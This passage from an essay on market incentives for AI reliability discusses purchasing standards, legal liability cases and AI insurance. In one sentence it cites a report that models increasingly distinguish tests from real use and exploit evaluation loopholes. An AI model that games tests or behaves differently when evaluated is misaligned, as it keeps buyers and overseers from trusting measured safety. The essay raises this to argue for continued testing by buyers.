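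The rapid growth of Grok's developer, now called SpaceXAI, also suggests that safety warnings have limited effect. The share of businesses paying it rose by 2.2 percentage points in October to 6.3%, even though government specialists had raised concerns about Grok. Kharazian attributes the growth to its coding product and a popular consumer agent. Buyers may not have known about the concerns, or may have believed that newer versions had resolved them.

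A better test would look at organizations that were already customers when OpenAI notified them, and compare their spending before and after the notice with that of similar businesses that received none. This would show how buyers respond to incidents that affect them, but it wouldn't capture the response of harmed organizations that weren't customers.

### Minimum standards in purchasing

Large buyers could refuse any tool that falls below a set level of reliability. Because 1% of businesses provide most of the leading developers' revenue, a few hundred companies with the same requirement could give developers a reason to work on reliability. Companies already do some of the testing this would require. Those in a16z's 2025 survey chose models through structured evaluations, using public benchmarks as a first filter and then running their own tests.

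Other evidence suggests that many purchases skip these steps. Tully and colleagues found that 47% of AI deals reached regular use, compared with 25% for ordinary business software. They see this as a sign that AI's immediate value lets it bypass the usual purchasing process. Individual users, rather than a purchasing department, initiated 27% of spending on AI applications, so a company standard might not apply to it.

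A standard also requires a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a tool fails on fewer than 1% of tasks, a buyer needs to see it complete 299 random tasks without a failure. A tool that fails on 0.5% of tasks meets the standard but has only a 22% chance of passing that test, and one that fails on 0.1% has a 74% chance. Buyers can reject fewer tools that meet the standard by sharing the cost of a test that covers thousands of tasks and allows a few failures.

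The main weakness is that good test results may not predict behavior in use. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A buyer can limit this problem by testing models on tasks from its own recent work and continuing to measure failures after the purchase.

Minimum standards also protect outsiders only if the buyer chooses to include them. Buyers can use the same power for other purposes, as the Pentagon did when it demanded fewer restrictions from Anthropic.

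### Legal liability

Courts can make a company pay for harm it would otherwise ignore. The best-known ruling is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the case of the bereavement discount described at the start. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. In February 2024, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument and held the airline responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a page or a chatbot.

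The award came to about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. A sum that small changes a company's behavior only if many customers claim it. Suppose each wrong answer costs a customer $800 but only one customer in 20 claims the money. The company then expects to pay $40 per wrong answer, so it will spend no more than $40 to prevent one, even though preventing it would be worth up to $800.

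The ruling also made the company that used the chatbot pay, not the developer of the underlying technology. In theory, this can be enough to make developers invest in safety. In Tsoy's main model, only the firms using the AI pay for accidents, but the developer still invests because safer models bring higher fees. An extension that makes the developer liable gives similar results. However, both versions depend on firms knowing which model is safer. If they can't tell, making them pay for accidents may never influence the developer.

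Claims against developers have had mixed results. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued because ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that the host was accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because OpenAI had warned that ChatGPT can be wrong and because the journalist hadn't believed the claim. That same month, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a teenager's death to go ahead against the chatbot company Character.AI. The parties later agreed to settle, so the case produced no final ruling on whether such a chatbot counts as a defective product.

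Of the three approaches, liability deals most directly with harm to third parties, because people can sue without having bought anything. Its main weakness is that an outsider has to discover that an AI system caused the harm, prove who was at fault and decide that the sum is worth pursuing. Someone who loses a few hundred dollars to an agent's error may never learn that an agent was involved.

### Insurance

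An insurer that charges more to cover unreliable tools gives buyers a reason to avoid them. In the invoice example, hidden errors cost $25,000 with tool A and $5,000 with tool B. An insurer that adds 20% for its expenses and profit would charge $30,000 to cover A and $6,000 to cover B. The buyer would see the difference in reliability as a difference in price, without running any tests. If the insurer couldn't tell the tools apart and half its customers used each, it would charge everyone $18,000. A fully insured firm would then have no financial reason to prefer B, and would choose A if it were even slightly cheaper.

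*Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (Yuan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) simulated a market with AI insurance. A language model made decisions for 300 imaginary firms in 11 industries over 300 days. The firms could buy AI from four sellers that differed in price, productivity and risk. To make the failures realistic, the researchers had an AI agent carry out more than 68,000 office tasks, such as tidying files and updating records, and converted its errors into financial losses.

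By the end, 84.38% of firms used AI when insurance was available and 74.97% when it was not. The average number of bankruptcies fell from 4.33 to 1.33. The researchers ran each version only three times, and the gain in adoption ranged from 5.92 to 13.38 percentage points, so its size is uncertain.

These results are about adoption, which is good for reliability only if firms choose reliable tools, and the simulation offers limited evidence on that. With insurance, the two sellers with the largest market shares had fairly balanced records on routine errors and severe losses, while the seller with the worst record on both had a small share. Insurance also lengthened the average contract with an AI seller by 16%. Because firms that renewed stayed with the same seller about 95% of the time, longer contracts could make a bad choice harder to correct.

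The simulation's largest gap is that it holds moral hazard constant. Moral hazard is the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. The simulation therefore can't show whether an insured firm would check fewer invoices or give an agent wider permissions. It also holds adverse selection constant. Adverse selection occurs when the firms most likely to have accidents are the most eager to buy insurance. Real insurers limit both problems with deductibles, inspections and conditions, such as requiring a person to approve large payments.

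Some insurers are refusing to cover AI. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, prepared optional clauses that remove harm from generative AI from general liability policies, for use from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability. Because a blanket exclusion applies equally to dependable and unreliable tools, it doesn't help buyers choose between them. Specialist cover fits the argument for insurance better. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London that pay when an AI tool performs well below its initial measured level.

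If a firm's insurance excludes AI failures, the firm must pay for its own losses from them, which gives it more reason to choose its AI carefully. The effect is weaker for harm to others, because the firm can lose no more than its assets. If a small firm with $200,000 in assets uses an AI agent that causes $5 million of damage to another company, that company bears at least $4.8 million of the loss unless insurance covers it.
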